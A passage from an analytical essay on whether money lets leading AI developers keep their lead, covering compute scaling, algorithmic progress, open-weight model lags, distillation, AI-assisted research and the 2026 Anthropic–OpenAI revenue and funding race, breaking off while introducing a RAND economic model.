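where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If *a* is 4 and the model is half a unit above the difficulty, it scores 88 percent. On this scale the original GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

Among models that share the same methods, capability rises with the logarithm of computing power. Each doubling of computing power adds about 0.12 units of capability, and each tenfold increase adds about 0.39. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so a developer that never changed its methods would have had to multiply its computing power by about 26 every year to keep up.

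### Better methods

No developer has had to do that, because methods improve too. This algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power. In 2022, for example, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same computing power as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and learned from more than four times as much text, and it did better on most tests.

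Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. With computing power fixed, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, slightly more than half of the actual improvement. But this estimate depends on how much capability improves from more computing power alone, which they could measure only in three families of Meta's Llama models. Depending on the family and the margin of error, the yearly gain in efficiency could range from none to fiftyfold, and better methods could account for less than a fifth of progress or as much as about nine tenths.

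Kaplan puts more weight on methods, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that many took far fewer and that people tend to overestimate the number, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

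A training run of 10²⁶ operations is cheap by the industry's standards. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. Anthropic spent about 70 times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026. Even several such runs would leave most of that budget for other work, such as experiments. That fits Kaplan's remark that computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A rich developer may benefit more from testing more ideas than from a bigger final training run.

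GPT-5 is an example of progress through better methods. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that OpenAI used less computing power in the first stage of training GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5, and put more work into the later stages. GPT-5 is still 0.56 units better than GPT-4.5, a gain that would have taken about 28 times the computing power with unchanged methods.

### How many months computing power is worth

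If everyone uses the same methods, a follower can match the leader's current model without buying more chips. It only has to wait until better methods make up for the chips it lacks. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and the leader has *R* times as much computing power, the wait in years is

ln *R* / ln 6.

For twice the computing power, this comes to 4.6 months. Followers don't usually stand still, though. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that the computing power behind the best models was growing about 4.5-fold a year. A follower whose computing power grows at that rate gains 27-fold a year in total (6 × 4.5), so it catches up with the leader's current model sooner:

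| Leader's computing power compared with the follower's | Wait if the follower buys no more | Wait if the follower's computing power grows 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.6 months | 2.5 months |
| 10 times | 15.4 months | 8.4 months |
| 100 times | 30.8 months | 16.8 months |

The figures in the middle column are sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency improved only fourfold a year, twice the computing power would be worth six months of algorithmic progress. If efficiency improved twentyfold, it would be worth less than three months.

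A developer's lead stays constant if its computing power remains a constant multiple of its rival's. A developer with twice as much stays about 2.5 months ahead, however much both grow. OpenAI's tenfold growth in computing power between 2023 and 2025 would have added nothing to its lead over a rival that also grew tenfold. The lead grows only if the multiple grows. Going from twice the rival's computing power to three times would lengthen the lead from about 2.5 months to four.

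Capital feedback therefore widens a lead only if the leader's funding grows faster than the follower's, and each additional month of lead costs more than the last.

### When the leader keeps its methods private

The table assumes that the follower learns each new method as soon as the leader does. Suppose instead that the leader's methods are six months ahead and it keeps them secret. Six months of progress makes each chip about 2.4 times as productive, so a leader with twice the chips has 4.9 times the follower's effective computing power. A follower that buys no more chips then needs 10.6 months to catch up, 4.6 because of the chips and six because of the methods.

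Secrecy of this kind adds to the lead once. The lead keeps growing only if the leader also improves its methods faster than its followers. Suppose the leader's efficiency rises sixfold a year, while that of a follower without access to its ideas rises threefold. If the leader starts with twice the follower's computing power, it is 7.6 months ahead at first, and the lead grows by another 7.6 months every year, even if neither company buys more chips.

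Money can buy some of that speed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

A developer with the same labour as its rival and twice the research computing power would work 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. In a year it would make as much progress as its rival makes in 16.4 months, so it would gain 4.4 months on its rival if nothing leaked. If the rival learned more than 4.4 months' worth of progress a year from the leader, the lead would shrink. This calculation does not account for the possibility that good ideas get harder to find, which would slow the leader first.

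### How far followers trail

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to measure because anyone can download and test them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched each major open-weight model's score.

| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 71 days |
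| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days |

The lag has no clear trend, although the leading developers' spending multiplied over these years. If more money steadily widened the lead, later open-weight models should have trailed by more. The top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was closer to the leaders at its release than Llama had been two years earlier.

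These numbers are easy to misread. Kimi's lag grew from 64 days to 93 between its release and 3 December only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Proprietary scores also rise in jumps, so one extra point can change a lag by weeks. The lag also depends on the skill being measured. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on the research group Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills and found that the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3, matched the best proprietary models of six to seven months earlier.

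Other estimates fall in the same range. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI had estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models of all kinds had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap had ranged from four to 14 months.

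Benchmarks can make a trailing model look closer to the leaders than it is in practice. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one set can't measure the gap over several years. They also say that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although it was only about four months behind by Raschka's measure. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich, so the open-weight models of 2026 may be closer to the leaders in practice than R1 was.

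Grogan argues that open-weight models had reached parity for most tasks by early 2026, so expensive training no longer protects a leader. The measured lags don't support full parity. But a three-month lag hardly matters to customers whose tasks an older model could already do, because they have little reason to pay for the newest one.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its general index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A follower that stayed four months behind would therefore trail by almost twice as many points as it did before April 2024.

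Under the conversion from the previous sections, a three-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 2.3 times in effective computing power, and a six-month lag to about 5.2 times. If the leaders' advantage in chips is larger than their lead implies, the followers must be making up the difference with better methods or by copying.

### How methods and abilities leak

AI labs used to learn each other's methods mainly from published papers. DeepMind's public Chinchilla paper found that a model should be trained on about 20 fragments of text per parameter, and Grogan notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 22. V3 also activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each fragment, a technique that American researchers had helped develop openly. DeepSeek reported a training cost of less than $6 million, which covered the final run but not the experiments that led to it.

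Leading AI developers now publish much less about their best methods. In 2026, Anthropic let METR study its research from the inside, then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's reason was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes its rivals don't already have this information.

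A rival can also learn from the product itself through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. This is a normal way to make a cheaper version of one's own model, but it also works on a competitor's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accusation comes from a competitor, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of Kimi's ability came from Claude. Still, selling a model to the public gives followers something to copy, so turning a lead into revenue, the first step of the feedback loop, also helps rivals catch up.

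Staff take ideas with them when they leave. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Kaplan's work on scaling laws was as useful to the new company as to the old one. California, where both companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A good training idea may also be easier to take to a new job than TSMC's manufacturing skill, because it often fits in a few lines of code. The new employer still needs the computing power to use it.

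Open weights limit how far behind the frontier anyone has to be. A company with enough chips to run Kimi K3.1 Pro can download it and be about three months behind the public frontier on Raschka's index, without training a model. Amazon trained its own model and ended up about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

American export controls work against all these channels by limiting the chips that Chinese developers can buy. They slow the spread of ideas much less than the flow of hardware, and some chips still get through. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. If controls left a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power, it would be 8 to 15 months behind, according to the table above. The measured Chinese lags are mostly shorter, so either the real chip shortage is milder than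 that or the other channels partly make up for it. Controls may hurt a follower's research, which needs chips for daily experiments, more than its ability to copy one finished model.

### Models the public hasn't seen

All these lags are between models that anyone can use. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones. Kaplan's charts support this for Anthropic. They include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 describes the November model as a marked jump over Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released.

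A follower's true lag is its public lag plus the time the leader holds its models back, minus the time the follower holds back its own. If the public lag is three months, and the leader waits four months to release a model while the follower waits one, the follower is six months behind, twice the public lag. A four-month wait is realistic, since Anthropic's August model was already more than three months old when Kaplan published his charts.

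The bias matters less when comparing two leaders than when comparing a leader with open-weight developers, which have reason to release quickly because they need users and attention. OpenAI also disclosed an unreleased model in November, and if both leaders hold their models back for about the same time, the gap between their public models roughly matches the real one.

Holding a model back protects it from distillation, but the model then brings in no revenue. A leader that relies on secrecy to stay ahead therefore has to fund itself with revenue from older models or money from investors. It can still use the unreleased model for its own research.

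### AI that does AI research

Using AI for AI research could change how long leads last. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out ways to track this use. The company estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

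If Claude instantly did the 26 percent of research work that it leads, and people did the other 74 percent at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The share alone doesn't determine the real gain, which could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller because people have to check what Claude does.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other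 reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. According to *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, that jump delivered more than eight months of progress at the earlier pace in two months. But Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was less than a month ahead of the old trend by Anthropic's own figures.

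Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and if that extra computing power is counted separately, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling research labour (human or AI) without adding computing power makes research 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. On this view, using AIs as researchers makes money more important to the race, because they need chips both to run on and to test their ideas.

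In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the company's trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said that AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

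Both statements could be true if the help arrived recently, or if it kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Either way, DeepMind wasn't falling behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Gemini was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. If AI research had already given Anthropic a runaway advantage, a competitor that had noticed no speed-up shouldn't have been catching up, at least among public models. METR's estimate of the acceleration also falls to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

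Even a large acceleration doesn't necessarily lengthen the lead in months. Suppose a leader is six months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to double its pace of research. The follower reaches the same point six months later and doubles its own pace. By then the gap in capability is twice as large, but the follower is also progressing twice as fast, so it still needs six months to reach the leader's current position. The same is true of further accelerations, as long as the follower gets each one with the same delay.

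The lead, measured in months, grows only if the follower gets less out of AI research than the leader did at the same stage. A shortage of chips could cause this, since a follower with half the computing power can run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments. Secrecy could also cause it, if the leader stopped selling the models most useful for research. If the leader keeps selling them, its rivals can use them to get more out of their own research. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year, so a close race in late 2026 is only weak evidence that the race will stay close.

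## What investors' money has done to the ranking of AI companies

If money extends a lead, the developers with the most money in one year should do better in the next. We can roughly check this for 2022 to 2026, when some developers had many times as much money as others and the order at the top changed. The table shows which independent developer had raised the most from investors, which developer had the best public models, and which earned the most from selling them.

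| Year | Most money from investors | Best public models | Most revenue from models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI, with Anthropic and Google close behind | OpenAI |
| 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in turn | OpenAI |
| 2026 | OpenAI until November, then Anthropic | Anthropic in spring, Anthropic and OpenAI close together by autumn | Anthropic from about the middle of the year |

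From 2023 to 2026, funding predicted which AI company would have the most revenue no better than assuming that the previous year's leader would stay in front. OpenAI had raised the most by the end of 2022, 2023 and 2024, and it had the most revenue in each following year. But it was already first in 2022, when its revenue was only $28 million, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*. Both methods were therefore right for three years, and both were wrong in 2026, the only year in which the leader changed.

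Money predicts rank even less well when the comparison includes companies that don't need outside investors. Alphabet made an operating profit of about $75 billion in 2022, more than 2,600 times OpenAI's revenue, and has been richer than any independent developer since. Google was still behind for most of the period. Its Gemini 3 model beat Anthropic's on some tests in November 2025, but Anthropic again led most leaderboards later that month, according to *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025).

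Having enough money did matter for staying competitive. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) revisited 14 start-ups that had looked like front-runners in early 2024 and found that nine had stalled. Three of the ten best-funded had gone bankrupt, lost their staff to a larger company or been severely diminished. They were well funded by 2024 standards, but the cost of a competitive model rose faster than they could raise money.

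### How Anthropic passed OpenAI

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was ahead in nearly everything money can buy. It had 800 million weekly users and had signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Kahn that her company was "a minor player, comparatively" in computing power. Anthropic expected to spend $2.8 billion more cash in 2025 than it took in. OpenAI used up $8.5 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026). Anthropic had spent about a quarter as much as OpenAI on training, according to SaaStr's summary of confidential accounts published by the Wall Street Journal.

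By the summer of 2025, Anthropic was slightly ahead of OpenAI in one part of the market. It earned $3.1 billion from companies that connect their own software to a model, while OpenAI earned $2.9 billion. Anthropic's models had led most public tests of programming, and in February 2025 it had released Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. You and Bye suggest that such tools became good enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to set off a burst of spending, much as ChatGPT had done three years earlier.

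The change was visible in advance to anyone who compared growth rates. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold, and projected that the two would cross in mid-2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in December 2025 that it was "maybe even the most likely world" in which his company passed OpenAI within a year, as Fortune (2026) recalled. By the companies' own figures it took four months:

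| Annualised revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $2.0 billion | $0.09 billion |
| January 2025 | $5.5 billion | $1 billion |
| January 2026 | $21 billion | $9 billion |
| April 2026 | $24 billion | $30 billion |
| July 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion |
| September 2026 | $50 billion | $71 billion |

OpenAI's January figures are You and Bye's combined totals for OpenAI and Anthropic minus Anthropic's revenue. The other figures come from You and Bye; Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*; Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*; Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026); and a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026).

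The two columns measure revenue slightly differently. When a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use Claude, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales through cloud providers. Mills reports that OpenAI's September figure would have been about $70 billion by Anthropic's method, very nearly equal to Anthropic's.

This makes it uncertain when Anthropic passed OpenAI. Anthropic's method raises OpenAI's September revenue by 40 percent. With the same adjustment, OpenAI would have had about $34 billion in April, still ahead of Anthropic, and at least $56 billion in July, probably less than Anthropic's $65 billion. On a comparable basis, Anthropic therefore seems to have passed OpenAI between April and July, close to Epoch AI's forecast, although the right adjustment for those months may not be 40 percent.

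OpenAI soon closed much of the gap. Its president, Greg Brockman, said growth had slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after the company launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). From July to September, OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by up to a quarter and Anthropic's by 9 percent. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weak quarter partly to a period when the quality of its models slipped relative to its rivals'. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 13 percent of the business spending on AI that the expense platform Ramp tracks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable took about 8 percent. Anthropic then added $10 billion of annualised revenue in October alone. Because revenue growth shifts this quickly, neither company can count on its current revenue to fund a lead next year.

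### When investors changed sides

Investors moved towards Anthropic gradually at first. In March 2025 they valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion, a ratio of almost five to one. By the autumn the figures were $500 billion and $183 billion, and by March 2026 they were $852 billion and $380 billion, a ratio of just over two to one. On 28 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which made it more valuable than OpenAI.

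The amounts each company raised changed more sharply than the valuations. From January to April, OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $30 billion. From May to November, Anthropic raised about $183 billion and OpenAI $11 billion. Most of Anthropic's total came from its November share offering. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering grew from the $81.3 billion first announced to $93.5 billion when the banks used an option to buy more shares, and business partners bought another $26.0 billion of stock privately at the same price. The two sales totaled $119.5 billion, of which about $117.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders.

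OpenAI was trying to raise money at the same time. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, so it cut the target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and it had secured about $11 billion by early November. In December it was still looking for the rest and had given investors more time, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, who told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI".

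Investors quickly reward whichever company is ahead, but it is much less clear that the reward keeps it ahead. OpenAI had the higher valuation and larger funding rounds for more than three years, and it closed its largest round up to then only weeks before Anthropic reported higher revenue. Anthropic rose in programming before it raised most of its money, much as TSMC passed Intel in technology before passing it in spending.

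The contrast between the two halves of 2026 exaggerates how far investors turned against OpenAI, because the company had less need to raise money after it had just raised $122 billion. Investors may also have been reacting to its losses more than its rank. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, about 24 times Anthropic's, and Landymore notes that this was more than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding.

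Anthropic also didn't get a much higher valuation per dollar of revenue than OpenAI. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 21 times its annualised revenue in September. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation was about 18 times its revenue, counted by Anthropic's method. Anthropic's figure also includes stock options and other shares that employees may receive later. Without them, AsiaOne puts the valuation at $1.1 trillion, or about 15 times revenue. The comparison may overstate OpenAI's multiple, though, because OpenAI couldn't find enough buyers at its price.

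Bad news about one developer can also make it harder for all of them to raise money. AI shares fell in October after OpenAI's revenue turned out to be lower than investors had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Six weeks later, Anthropic sold shares at a valuation below the $2 trillion many had first expected.

### Rich companies that stayed behind

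xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had no trouble raising money. It reached third place quickly and raised another $20 billion in a single round at the start of 2026. You and Bye report that it earned less than $1 billion a year before Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took it over that February, so the round brought in more than 20 times its annual revenue. That money did not make it a leader in sales.

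According to a SpaceX filing cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to use some of its computing power. Investors who paid for xAI's data centres have thus added to the capacity of a company xAI was challenging. The rent also gives SpaceX money for xAI's next models, so it may sustain a rival that would otherwise depend on Musk and his investors.

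Meta had even more to spend. It invested more than $70 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, and paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI in a deal that brought Scale's founder to Meta to lead its AI work. Yet AsiaOne describes Meta as one of Anthropic's largest customers. Meta has been trying to use Claude less as it improves its own models. Meta earns its money from advertising and doesn't need to sell models, so a ranking by model revenue understates what it gets from AI. But it probably wouldn't buy so much from Anthropic if its own models were as good for the same work.

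Google has done better than either, though its spending has also strained its finances. *AI is becoming a financial engineering business* (Joshi, 2026) reports that Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in 2026 for the first time since it went public in 2004. Joshi puts the AI infrastructure spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at $1.1 trillion since 2023, with another $745 billion planned for 2026. Of the four, only Google has regularly competed to have the best model.

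A hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder paid for the company's early work, and DeepSeek had no large funding rounds before R1 brought it within about four months of the frontier. S&P Global says China has since subsidised the company to help it win customers abroad. Despite this support, another Chinese developer, Moonshot, had a better open-weight model by late 2026.

These cases suggest that, above the tens of billions needed to compete, differences in funding have mattered less than what the companies chose to build and who built it. Anthropic concentrated on programming for businesses, while OpenAI spread its effort over a chatbot, a video app and shopping. The cases don't show that money is useless, because a company may spend more when it is behind, and Meta might have trailed further without its data centres.

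### Whether the decisive money has only just arrived

A reading of 2026 more favorable to the capital feedback loop is that earlier funding rounds were too small or too evenly matched to settle the ranking, and that the loop is only now being tested. Mowshowitz calculates that by October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it. Revenue had covered nearly all its other spending, so Anthropic overtook OpenAI while using only about $10 billion of its investors' money. The November offering raised its cash to nearly $250 billion before fees.

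OpenAI's position looks weaker. According to Blake, it projects internally that it will spend about $278 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030. The $133 billion it raised in 2026 covers a little less than half of that. Not counting the cash it already had, it must raise roughly another $145 billion, grow faster or spend less. Any further fundraising would come after a fall in AI shares. Level 3 survived the telecom bust by raising money when others couldn't, and Anthropic may have done something similar.

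Cash can help before a company spends it, because it reassures suppliers and potential hires. But turning a contract into working chips takes years, so if Anthropic's money widens its lead, the effect might not show until 2027 or later.

But this reading would have sounded just as convincing about OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI had by then raised $122 billion in one round, more than any company before it, and its valuation was over twice Anthropic's. Within months it had lost first place in both revenue and valuation. The Financial Times, quoted in The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026), says it is "too soon to say OpenAI has missed its window". OpenAI plans to go public in the first half of 2027.

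Anthropic and OpenAI are also closer in planned computing power than in cash. By November, Anthropic had committed to spend $895 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. Deutscher reports that The Information counted more than $665 billion of chip and data centre commitments at OpenAI in July. If the computing power they use ended up in the same proportion, Anthropic would have about 1.35 times as much as OpenAI, which is worth about one month of lead by the conversion in the previous section. This estimate is rough because the two totals cover different periods and the companies may pay different prices. But Anthropic would need a far larger advantage in chips, or a growing advantage in methods, for its money to put it too far ahead to catch.

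### Costs, suppliers and prices

When demand exceeds a leading AI company's plans, each extra dollar it spends buys less computing power, as Anthropic's third quarter shows. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the previous quarter, to $17.0 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing power that it had rented at short notice, for much more than it pays under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

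The loss included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss isn't a sign of serious trouble.

Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments is a bigger risk. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), an Associated Press report. That is more than four fifths of a year's revenue at the October rate. The $895 billion leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). These commitments make sense if revenue keeps growing.

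Some of Anthropic's suppliers borrow to buy chips. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that if loans become scarce or expensive, its capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Anthropic's reserves protect it from its own lenders, but not from a supplier's difficulty borrowing.

Many suppliers also own shares in the developers they serve, and they rarely back just one. The buyers in Anthropic's private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Microsoft has also invested in at least four of OpenAI's funding rounds. Nvidia and Amazon joined OpenAI's March round, and Amazon had earlier promised Anthropic $8 billion. According to Anthropic's prospectus, its business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so they gain little control in return for their money, but they profit whichever of their customers wins.

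Some of this money returns to the investor as payment for computing power. Suppose a cloud provider buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer agrees to rent $30 billion of computing power from it. If the provider keeps 40 cents of each dollar of rent after costs, it earns $12 billion, so it profits even if the shares become worthless, provided the developer pays its bills. A provider can therefore afford to fund several developers, including some it expects to lose to rivals. S&P Global warns that such deals inflate the technology companies' earnings and concentrate risk, because one developer's failure would hurt investors, suppliers and their other customers at once.

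Anthropic's growth also benefits a competitor, Google. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud, and Joshi reports that Google has put together a further $200 billion financing arrangement with Broadcom and several investment firms for Anthropic's chips and data centres. Google earns more as Anthropic grows, and it can spend those earnings on Gemini. Samsung had no such link with its rivals in memory chips.

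Prices make it harder to turn a lead into revenue, the first step of the loop. Kahn found in late 2025 that most businesses would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on important tasks, but that this could change as models became more alike. AsiaOne cites a survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which 59 percent of executives at large companies planned to use open-weight models more over the next year because AI was costing more than they had budgeted.

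Joshi expects interchangeable models to make money more important. Customers who can't tell models apart will choose the cheapest, so the companies that can finance and run data centres at the lowest cost will win. That would be a kind of capital feedback loop, but it would favour Amazon, Microsoft and Google over the developer with the best model. It hasn't happened yet. In 2026, customers moved billions of dollars towards Anthropic and back towards OpenAI, depending on whose models they preferred.

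Investors in Anthropic can point to its existing customers. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, but argues that customers who have built Claude into their daily work won't leave so easily. By September 2026, companies that had already been customers a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. But a customer can spend that much more with Anthropic and still give more of its new business to OpenAI, just as Amazon's cloud customers stayed while its market share fell.

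### The pitch deck, three years later

In 2023, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to be caught in later cycles. In one week of November 2026, it raised more than 23 times the amount it had hoped in 2023 to raise over two years. Anthropic was right that building the best models would take enormous sums, and if anything its estimate was far too low.

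If "anyone" meant new companies, the prediction has held up fairly well commercially. You and Bye found that every developer specialising in AI models, apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, had less than $1 billion in annual revenue in the latest figures you had. The prediction has held up badly on technology, because followers with a small fraction of the leaders' money have kept releasing models that anyone can download and that are only months behind.

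If "anyone" included the leaders' closest rivals, the evidence so far is against the claim. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could each claim to have the best model in late 2025, and OpenAI had nearly matched Anthropic's revenue by the following September. Anthropic's own success in catching up also counts against its argument. At PitchBook's rate, a lead held at the end of 2025 would shrink to between a quarter and a half of its size in a year.

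The deck's prediction was about training cycles after 2026, so it is too early to call it wrong. Anthropic will have far more money to train the models in those cycles than it had for any earlier model. If they do put Anthropic well ahead of every rival, it will be hard to attribute the lead entirely to investors' money, because Claude may be doing much of the research by then.

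## When the whole loop widens a gap

The previous sections mostly tested the links of the capital feedback loop one at a time, but links that look modest separately can still widen a gap if each one feeds the next. The closest thing to a formal model of the complete loop is Sytsma's February 2026 RAND report on decisive economic advantage. It models competition between two economies, a leading bloc and a following one, each of which could be a country or a group of countries. Both use artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the model as AI that can do any job a person can.

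An advantage is decisive in Sytsma's sense if the gap keeps widening beyond the follower's power to close it, whatever its current size. A bloc only slightly ahead can therefore have a decisive economic advantage, while one with ten times its rival's income doesn't if the gap is closing.

### The gaps and how they change

The model follows four gaps between the leader and the follower:

- Technology (*x*): how productive each bloc's AI and methods are.
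- Deployment (*z*): how much work AI does in each economy.
- Hardware (*h*): the chips, data centres and power available to run AI.
- Capital (*k*): all other buildings and equipment per person.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The income gap per person is

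*y* = 0.3*k* + 0.7(*x* + *z*),

where 0.3 is capital's usual share of income. Three equations then describe how the gaps change each year:

change in *x* = head start + λ_x × *x* + β × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)

change in *z* = head start + ρ × *x* + λ_z × *z* − τ × (any excess of *z* over *h*)

change in *h* = head start + μ × *y* + λ_h × *h*

The head starts are temporary advantages that last between three months and two years and then fade. The other coefficients stay the same throughout a simulation:

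| Coefficient | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
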